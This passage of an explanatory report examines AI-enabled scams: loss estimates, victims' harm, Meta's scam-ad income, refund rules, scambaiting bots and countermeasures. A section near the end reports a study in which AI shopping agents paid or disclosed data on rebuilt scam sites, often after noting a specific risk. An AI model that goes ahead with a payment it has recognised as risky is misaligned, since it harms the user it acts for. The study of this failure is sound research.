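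Partial automation could make conditions worse for workers, because a manager whose workers can answer several victims at once may raise their quotas instead of releasing anyone. Good translation also lets syndicates traffic people from more countries, since workers no longer need to speak the victims' language. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to make job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas. Its members also used ChatGPT while keeping records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts.

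## How much money do AI-enabled scams take?

Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 to crimes they connected with AI. Estimates that allow for unreported scams range from roughly $4 billion to $8 billion. All of these figures depend on whether victims noticed the AI, and none measures how much the same criminals would have taken without it.

The $893 million comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which totals the complaints filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Gallup's survey, *United States of Scams* (2026), also reached victims who never complained to anyone. *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crimes. It was published by the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group that is suing Meta over scam advertisements.

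| Source | All losses in 2025 | Part linked to AI | What links a case to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion reported | $893 million | The complaint refers to AI |
| Gallup | $68 billion estimated | About $8 billion, if AI scams cost the same as others | The victim or a relative says so when asked |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion estimated | $6.3 billion | The FBI's figure, multiplied by 7.1 |

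### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them mentioned AI. The average loss in those was $39,946, about the same as in other online fraud. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud produced 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion in losses, and the AI complaints equal 4.9% of that number and 5.0% of that money. The comparison is approximate because some AI complaints concern harassment or stolen data. The average loss for all complaints was about half as large, at $20,699, partly because the total includes 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar messages, with average losses of about $1,100.

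Averages for particular crimes differ more. In the table below, business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier, often from a hacked account, to get a company to send money.

| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints about that crime | Average loss where AI came up | Average loss in all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $118,000 |
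| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Posing as the government | 260 | 0.8% | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $123,000 |

Complaints mentioning AI involved larger losses in investment fraud but smaller ones in romance and technical support fraud. The email figure comes from only 135 complaints with $30 million in losses, so one very large theft, such as the US$25 million Arup lost through a deepfake video call, could change it substantially. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, although these account for $799 million of the losses.

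Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI losses. The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence at all, so a complaint about a fake platform that promised to trade with AI would count, even if the criminals used no AI themselves. The FBI doesn't say how many complaints are of this kind.

Scams that imitate a relative in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning, cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the total for AI-enabled scams.

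Only 2.7% of complaints about romance and confidence fraud mentioned AI. That share is hard to believe as a measure of AI use, because all 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved.

### Gallup's $68 billion

Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which excludes most identity theft and card fraud but includes scams by phone or post. Six per cent said they had personally been scammed in 2025, which Gallup estimates to be 15.1 million people. Another 4% said someone else in their household had been scammed.

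The average loss in the scams people described was $5,578. Multiplying that by 15.1 million victims gives $84 billion, not $68 billion, because the $5,578 includes losses by other members of the household. Gallup left those out of its national total, since it was projecting from individuals, and used the average among people who were victims themselves:

total loss = 5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

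Gallup gives a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The range is wide because a few large losses determine the total. The median loss was only $500. About 300 people in the sample were victims themselves, so each represents about 52,000 adults. A single respondent who lost $50,000 therefore adds $2.6 billion to the national estimate.

Very large losses are especially hard for a survey of this size to measure. In 2025 the FBI heard from 18,589 people who had lost more than $100,000 in crimes involving cryptocurrency. A random sample of 5,173 adults would have only about a 30% chance of including any of them. It would miss a large part of the losses if it included none of these people, and exaggerate the losses if it included one.

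Other factors make the total too low. Gallup asked each household only about its most costly scam of the year and did not count scams against children and teenagers. Some people will also have forgotten a scam or chosen not to mention it.

The Stop Scams Alliance, a coalition, brought together the study's funders, which include Meta, JPMorganChase, AT&T, the dating company Match Group, the American Bankers Association's foundation, and the fraud-protection companies Feedzai and Netcraft. Banks, phone companies and social platforms disagree about who should pay for scams, so no single interest controls the funding. But all of them could benefit from a finding that scams come from everywhere. Gallup did find that no channel dominated. 17% of scams began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call and 12% with a social media post.

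### Where the $8 billion comes from

Gallup asked people whose households had been scammed whether the scam involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. The FBI's share is smaller partly because its complainants have to bring up AI themselves.

Twelve percent of $68 billion is about $8 billion. The 12% comes from a sample of 472 people, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%. The estimate runs from $3 billion, using the low ends of the ranges for both the percentage and the dollar total, to $17 billion, using the high ends.

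The calculation also assumes that AI scams cost the same as others. If they cost k times as much, their share of the money is

share of losses = 0.12 × k / (0.12 × k + 0.88)

If the average AI scam costs victims twice as much as other scams, AI scams account for 21% of losses, or about $15 billion. If it costs half as much, they account for 6%, or about $4 billion. The FBI's averages suggest that AI scams cost about the same as others across online fraud as a whole, but Gallup also counted many small scams that nobody would report to the FBI.

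### Multiplying the reported losses

Gallup found that 79% of scams were reported to somebody, usually a bank, but only 13% were reported to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Consumer Federation of America took a similar rate, 14%, from a 2017 government survey that asked 51,200 adults about reporting fraud to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives about 7.1, and multiplying $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion.

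That method works only if victims report large and small losses equally often. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledged in the first edition, in March 2026, that large losses may be reported more often, but it applied the same rate anyway. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more.

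A rough check is to compare dollar losses directly. The FTC received reports of about $16 billion in losses in its 2025 financial year, or 24% of Gallup's $68 billion. That implies a multiplier of a little over 4, which would raise the FBI's AI figure to about $3.8 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the FTC also collects reports from states and other organisations.

The 14% figure also introduces an error in the other direction, because it covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and many of those go to local police and never reach the FBI. In Gallup's survey, 18% of scams were reported to state or local police and 7% to federal law enforcement.

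The federation describes its multiplier as conservative and lists studies with reporting rates from 2.6% to 43%. Applied to the AI scam losses reported to the FBI, those rates would put true losses between $2 billion and $34 billion. Official estimates also span a wide range. People over 60 reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC put their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost Americans of all ages as much as $195.9 billion that year, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

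The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the total, but the $148.2 billion total already includes the AI complaints.

### What victims cannot see

A multiplier can account for people who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that a language model had written the messages, or who mistook a human caller with a good script for AI. Gallup relied on its respondents to judge whether AI was involved, and warns that they may have found it hard to tell.

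The two errors shift the survey's figure in opposite directions, as they do for software that detects AI text. Gallup's result therefore fits both a low and a high rate of AI use in scams. If AI played a part in only 5% of scams, half of those victims noticed, and 10% of the others blamed AI by mistake, the survey would show 12%. It would also show 12% if AI played a part in half of all scams, 22% of those victims noticed, and 2% of the others blamed AI by mistake.

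Accounts from scam-compound insiders suggest that the true share is high for some scams. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this fraud in 2025. If ChatGPT use is as routine in the compounds as the insiders say, most of that money went to AI-enabled scams. That would be several times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses, even without counting unreported losses.

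AI did not necessarily cause those losses, however. If AI multiplies what a scam operation takes by m, the amount that AI adds is

added loss = total loss × (1 − 1/m)

If AI raised the criminals' takings by a tenth (m = 1.1), it added about $650 million of the $7.2 billion. If it raised them by half, it added $2.4 billion, and if it doubled them, $3.6 billion. Nobody has measured m for the money that scams take. The nearest evidence is the university phishing test, in which personalising emails with AI less than doubled the clicks.

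### Did losses jump when generative AI arrived?

The FBI's annual loss totals have grown rapidly every year since 2020, but they grew fastest before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Winters (2026), the Consumer Federation's director of AI and privacy, told a Senate committee in July that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which Winters dated to the end of 2023.

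In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable American fraud losses of $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, and gave the growth rate as 32% a year. The last column of the table applies that rate to Deloitte's starting figure so that the forecast can be tested against the same totals.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth in a year | Deloitte's path at 32% a year |
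|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $21.4 billion |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The largest dollar increases were in 2024 and 2025, at more than $4 billion each. The series shows no sudden break, but AI could still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed further without it.

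Deloitte's forecast looks accurate so far, but mainly as a forecast of losses to all internet crime. Deloitte scored each of the 26 crimes the FBI tracks for exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates for them. Its starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023. The $40 billion it forecast is therefore misleading as a figure for AI fraud alone. Victims linked $0.9 billion of their 2025 losses to AI.

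To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by 38% a year, faster than in any year since 2022. They have already nearly reached the roughly $22 billion in Deloitte's conservative forecast for 2027, according to Biometric Update.

Deloitte's forecast looks least accurate for email, where language models seemed likely to help criminals most. Its "aggressive" scenario put AI email fraud at $11.5 billion by 2027. Total losses to business email compromise, with or without AI, rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.0 billion in 2025, or about 4% a year. Companies may have improved their payment checks over the same period, so AI may still have helped email fraudsters.

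### British losses by type of scam

Britain has better data on trends because its banks report confirmed cases, whether or not victims contact the police. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 but less than the £1.31 billion of 2021. More than half of the 2025 total was unauthorised fraud, mostly using stolen card details. Authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, is closest to the scams in the American surveys. It rose by 19% to £576.4 million, slightly below the £583.2 million of 2021.

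Losses rose overall but fell for some types of scam. Investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams each took record amounts. Together they took £437 million, 35% more than in 2024. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million and losses to other kinds of impersonation fell to £36.9 million, both the lowest since the data began in 2020.

Cloned voices and deepfakes should be most useful for impersonation, so the decline in impersonation scams is evidence that they have not transformed British fraud. The evidence is not strong, because the decline could also be due to British banks now warning customers and checking that the name on an account matches the person they mean to pay. Those checks work less well against investment scams, whose victims intend to pay the criminal's account.

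The increase in investment and romance scams may also partly reflect older scams. UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms it, and victims can take years to realise they have been scammed, so some of the 2025 cases will have begun before scammers had good AI tools.

UK Finance does not count AI cases. In a foreword to its report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, assert that criminals use AI to scale up attacks but give no number. They also report that scam attempts rose by 62% at nine British financial institutions, while confirmed cases of authorised fraud across the industry rose by 7%. If both figures are right, most of the extra attempts failed, as one would expect if attempts had become cheaper.

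Fraud that begins online doesn't necessarily involve AI, since a person can write a fake marketplace advert in a minute without it. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* nonetheless attributes to AI the fact that two-thirds of authorised fraud cases began online.

### Who loses most

The FBI's figures suggest that scams harm older people most, while Gallup found no difference between age groups in the share of people scammed. Both can be right, because the FBI's most striking figures measure money lost.

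| Age | Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.74 billion | $11,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.68 billion | $29,500 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed about 29% of the online fraud complaints in which the complainant gave an age. They make up roughly 30% of American adults, so they complained about as often as younger adults. But they lost far more per complaint, probably in part because they have more savings to lose. The FTC found something similar in its 2023 reports. Adults over 60 were less likely than younger ones to report losing money, but the median loss was $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those 80 and over.

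Gallup's survey could not have reliably shown the same pattern in money lost, because about 300 personal victims are too few to compare average losses by age. Respondents also had to know they had been scammed and be well enough to take part. The FBI's data may include someone with dementia who lost their savings, if a relative filed the complaint.

The difference by age also appears in the AI complaints. People over 60 filed 3,143 of them, or 14%, but had 39% of the losses. They lost an average of $112,000 each, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. AI came up in 1.6% of their complaints and 2.4% of other people's. They may encounter AI less often or be less likely to recognise it, but the data cannot show which.

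Income matters more than age in how much damage a loss does. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports that 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree had been scammed, compared with 4% of those with one, and that the rate was 9% for Hispanic adults, 8% for Black adults and 5% for white adults. Lower-income households were also more likely to be victims. Even so, Gallup considers demographic traits generally poor predictors of who will be scammed.

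Among scammed households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% said the loss caused severe or moderate financial hardship, compared with 46% of all scammed households. One woman in her thirties lost $1,250 in rent and two more months' payments to a fake rental listing, which was all the money she and her former husband had saved for the move. A loss like hers would add little to a national total that depends on six-figure investment frauds.

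In two-thirds of scams the victim recovered nothing. Even among victims who got everything back, 38% described severe or moderate hardship. One woman who waited three days for a refund said a delay that long can leave someone without petrol money to get to work.

### Harm that the totals leave out

Gallup found that 73% of people in scammed households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, and 28% called the effect very negative. Among people whose relative had been the victim, 65% reported harm. In Britain, a government survey of fraud victims found that 86% felt anger and 73% felt stress, according to BioCatch (2025).

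These answers describe how people remember feeling. Neither survey compared victims with similar people who had not been scammed, or followed victims to see how long their distress lasted. Gallup did not report separately on scams involving AI, so there is no evidence on whether being deceived by a machine is worse than by a person.

In Gallup's 20 longer interviews, many victims said that the emotional effect outweighed the financial one. They described shame at having involved relatives and fear of being scammed again. One woman who had lost money through a fake social media advertisement found the birthday jewellery she wanted for her daughter on another site but was afraid to buy it. Fraud totals don't include the sales that honest sellers lose in this way.

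Dollar losses understate the harm most in extortion. Among the AI complaints that the FBI classified by type, extortion was the second most common crime, with 1,764 cases, but it accounted for only $2.9 million in losses. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs to persuade families that they had kidnapped a relative. A parent who believes such a picture for an hour but pays nothing adds a complaint to the FBI's data but no losses. People aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 and lost $126,391, about 0.01% of all losses in AI complaints.

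## Who can stop AI-enabled scams, and what works?

The best evidence for any measure against scams comes from Britain, where since October 2024 banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into paying a criminal. The rule has cut losses by £73 million a year, according to an independent evaluation. The victim sees every stage of a scam without knowing it is one, while AI companies, social platforms, phone networks and banks each see only one stage. Platforms can also earn money while the scam continues.

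### AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals can read what scammers ask their models to write. They earn only a fraction of a cent per message, so banning a scammer costs them almost nothing in lost sales. But they lose nothing when a victim pays, so they have little financial reason to search hard for scammers. Searching too aggressively would also cut off honest people who use the same models to translate their messages.

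AI companies publish reports on the scammers they ban, but no evidence that the bans reduce losses. A banned scammer can open another account, move to a rival's model or run an open model on their own computer. Moderation filters miss nearly all romance-baiting.

### Meta's income from scam advertisements

Platforms know who paid for an advertisement, who saw it and who complained, and they earn money by showing it. In late 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Reuters reported the projection in November 2025, based on internal documents, in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

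Part of the $16 billion comes from advertisements for illegal gambling and banned medical products. A narrower estimate covers "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or about $1.30 per thousand shown. Neither estimate separates advertisements made with AI from the rest.

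Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate advertisements and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall could reflect fewer scams, but people also stop reporting when their reports lead to nothing. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

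According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspects below that threshold. Suppose the software rates 100 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudsters, and 80 of them are. Banning them all would stop 80 fraudsters and cut off 20 honest businesses. Meta's policy would let all 100 keep advertising at a higher price. Stone said that tests after the price rise showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

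Horwitz tested Meta's controls by running advertisements that promised an absurd 10% weekly return. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta's system offered to improve them with AI.

### Checking who the advertisers are

The most direct remedy is to check every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). In tests, Meta found that scam advertisements fell by as much as 29% in the few markets that required checks. But its system then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost income and moved the harm abroad.

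Taiwan got Meta to comply by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements have since fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. These declines are much larger than 29%, but Taiwan also scanned Meta's advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for public reports, so identity checks probably caused only part of them.

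Checks on advertisers also have weaknesses. A consultancy that Meta hired found that Chinese fraudsters use AI to forge documents in case Meta asks for them. Stone says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified.

Outsiders cannot easily measure progress either. Regulators in Japan judged Meta by searching its public advertisement library. Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found, partly to make them "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform. That is true, but the deletions make the regulators' search results a poor sample of Meta's other advertisements.

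### Suits and fines

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertisements in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026, Santa Clara County, California, in May, and Rhode Island on 22 October. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers, and wants the court to appoint a monitor and make Meta give up its profits from the advertisements, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026).

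A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that blamed Meta's AI tools for investment scams, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims, as Law360 reported in *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

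The largest threat to Meta's income comes from the EU. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine is over $12 billion, well above its annual income from "higher risk" advertisements. Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, according to its documents.

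Meta "firmly" rejects the finding and says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That total doesn't measure how many scam advertisements remained or how many people saw them.

### Phone networks and screening software

A phone company can see which number is calling, where the call entered the network and how many other calls the number makes. It does not normally examine what callers say, so it carries a cloned voice like any other. American phone companies must attach a digital signature to many calls so that the receiving company can check whether the caller is entitled to use the number. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but does not stop a scammer from using a cloned voice on a call from their own number. Much romance-baiting also takes place on WhatsApp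 and Telegram, where phone companies see only data.

Software on the phone can do more because it has access to the conversation. A Google feature on some Android phones analyses calls on the device and warns the user about patterns typical of scams. iPhones can ask unknown callers to state their name and purpose before the phone rings. People already use both, but there is no good public evidence on how much money these features save. A caller using AI could also answer the iPhone's question convincingly.

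Older screening software gives reason for caution. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes an average of 4.5 days to do so, according to research cited in *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why banks miss payments that victims make themselves

If a thief logs in to a customer's account, the bank may notice a new device or an unusual location. In a scam, the real customer logs in from their own phone and can answer every security question, as Bera points out in *A Pervasive Threat* (2025). The bank has to infer the deception from the amount, the recipient and the customer's past payments.

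Scams are also rare among payments, so even good software stops many honest payments. Suppose one payment in 20,000 is a scam, and a bank's software catches 80% of scams and wrongly stops 1% of other payments. Among 10 million payments, it would stop 400 scams and about 100,000 honest payments, or about 250 honest payments for every scam. Delaying those payments annoys customers, and a bank that does not have to refund victims gains little from the delays.

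### Who has to pay the victim back

Refund rules change what a bank gains by acting against scams. The table compares four jurisdictions' rules for payments that victims made themselves. All four give customers more protection when a thief makes the payment.

| | Does the bank have to refund the victim? | Can platforms or phone companies have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, up to £85,000 a claim, for most domestic transfers | No |
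| EU (agreed in November 2025, not yet applied) | If the scammer posed as the bank, or the bank lacked required fraud controls | Platforms must repay banks if they knew of fraudulent content and left it up |
| Australia (2025 law) | Only if the bank failed in its duty to prevent scams | Yes, on the same basis |
| US | No general federal duty | No |

Britain's refund rule gives victims the most certainty. The two banks involved split the refund equally, so the criminal's bank also has a reason to close suspicious accounts. The banks can refuse to refund a customer who was complicit or particularly careless, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The regulator had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but lowered the cap after parts of the banking industry objected.

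The EU's approach would recover some of the cost from platforms, which may hold the earliest evidence of a scam. Meta's products played a part in 54% of British payment scam losses in 2023, according to a British regulator cited by Reuters, but British banks pay the refunds. Australia's law covers more of the companies involved in a scam than Britain's does, but victims are less certain to get their money back because they must show that a company failed in its duties.

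US banks have had more freedom to refuse reimbursement. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023. They reimbursed victims of unauthorised fraud 38% of the time, down from 62% in 2019.

### Results of the British rule

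Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied the rule's first year. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer. The evaluation estimated that the rule reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%. For claims that the rule covers, they recovered 97%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) put refunds over the latest 12 months at £249.6 million.

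Fraud fell most at firms that had the most of it before the rule. The prospect of paying refunds may have made them improve their controls, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, so the pattern does not prove that the rule caused the improvement.

The fall may not contradict UK Finance's data, which showed losses to authorised fraud rising in 2025, because those figures include some scams from before the rule, whereas Frontier Economics dated each scam by its payment. Frontier Economics says it cannot draw conclusions about long-running scams, because victims had not yet reported many of them when it collected the data in December 2025. The £73 million is therefore better evidence about scams that victims notice quickly than about romance-baiting, which can last for months.

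Refunds could also make customers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The evaluation found no evidence of significant moral hazard or of payment firms leaving the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026).

The remaining gap is mostly in what the rule leaves out, such as international payments. An investment scammer can avoid the British rule by persuading a victim to send money abroad, and better refunds for domestic payments may make that route more attractive. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

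### Police

Police see few scams because few victims contact them. In a survey of American adults, 77% of people who had lost money to fraud or scams told their bank or the company involved, and only 8% told the police, according to Bera. Banks therefore have much more of the information that an investigation needs.

Even prompt reporting may not recover money lost to a scam. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. The recruiter estimated that friends had reported the account more than 100 times before Meta took it down. At least five people lost money. An Edmonton police investigator traced C$65,000 of it to Nigeria, where Canadian police had no power over the accounts.

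Larger cases can recover more. In March 2025, American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock scam that reached victims through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The seven people they charged were still believed to be abroad. Seizures like this return money to some victims, but they do not show whether police action reduces the number of scams.

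### AI that poses as a victim

Scambaiting means pretending to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time or learn where the money goes. Volunteers have done it by hand for years, and companies now use AI. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot with the voice of a talkative grandmother, and said Daisy had kept some scammers on the line for 40 minutes. That figure doesn't show whether any victim lost less money.

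Scambaiting software can also collect the numbers of mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive stolen money. Satyam and colleagues mathematically modelled a contest between such software and automated scammers. Scammers usually reveal an account only at the end of a conversation, so the decoy has to seem genuine until then. Scammers who are too trusting expose their accounts to decoys, but if they are too suspicious they drop real victims. In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up a large enough share of the scammers' contacts.

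A simpler calculation shows why the account numbers matter. A scammer breaks even when the share of decoys reaches

break-even share = (q × V − c) / (q × V + d × M)

Here q is the chance that a real target pays, V is the payment, c is the cost of a conversation, d is the chance that a decoy learns an account number, and M is the cost of replacing that account. Suppose that 1% of real targets pay $500. If decoys only waste time and each conversation costs the scammer $4 in labour, the scammer breaks even when 20% of targets are decoys. If software cuts the cost to 10 cents, the break-even share rises to 98%. But if one decoy in five also learns the number of an account that costs $100 to replace, it falls to about 20%.

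Bots like Daisy may therefore matter less as scammers automate, unless the bots also pass account numbers to banks. Xing, Wang and Yu (*Your Token Is Gone*, 2026) propose raising the scammer's computing costs instead, but have tested this only in the laboratory. Satyam and colleagues' results also come from simulations, and real scammers may change tactics in ways their model leaves out.

### When the shopper is an AI agent

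Some people now shop through web agents, AI systems that browse sites, fill in forms and pay for their users, and these agents can also end up at fake shops. For a November 2026 test, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents paid or disclosed information in 11% of tasks when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and in 35% when they ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the lowest and highest rates among the six models tested. Several of the six were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better.

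Most of the scams the agents fell for were ones they could recognise. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest, at 88%, but fell for only 18%, while DeepSeek's model recognised 98% and fell for the most. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the site said the deposit would not count towards the rental. Many agents treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site added.

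Agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

A one-sentence warning to check before paying or sharing details cut the average failure rate of the three models tested with it by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to nearly zero. It also lowered the completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real made almost no difference.

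Real shopping may be harder than this test, because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a warning sign before the payment, and many fake shops look normal until the goods fail to arrive. No people took the same test, so it does not show whether an agent is easier to fool than its user. If an agent is fooled, a bank would have to decide whether a customer who delegated the shopping had authorised the payment.

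### Advice to the public

Warnings protect people less well than they protect software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Training reduced the share who fell for them by less than two percentage points.

Advice to look for flaws is becoming less useful. Language models have removed the clumsy grammar that used to give scammers away, and most viewers do little better than chance at spotting realistic AI video. Such advice can also do harm if people trust a message because it has no mistakes.

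People can check a suspicious request through a separate channel without having to spot the fake. Somebody who gets a call from a frightened relative can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, because cloning a voice does not give the scammer control of that phone. An employee can do the same before making a payment an executive requested on a video call, as Arup's employee could have done. Families can also agree on a password, although a panicked person may forget to ask for it.

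The number has to come from the person's own records or another independent source, because one supplied by the seller or caller may be invented, as in Squire's simulated furniture scam. People still need to call when a message comes from a familiar account. Mike Lavery, a former army officer, lost C$40,000 to a scammer using the hijacked account of the Canadian recruiter. He had worked with her years before and called her only after he had invested.

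Calling back works badly against romance-baiting, because the victim has only ever reached the person through numbers the scammer answers. Checking the investment makes more sense, and victims can do this by typing in the address of the financial regulator's register and looking up the firm. They can also describe the plan to a friend or their bank before sending money. A demand for secrecy, such as the fake law firms' confidentiality agreements, remains a useful warning sign however convincing the fakes become.
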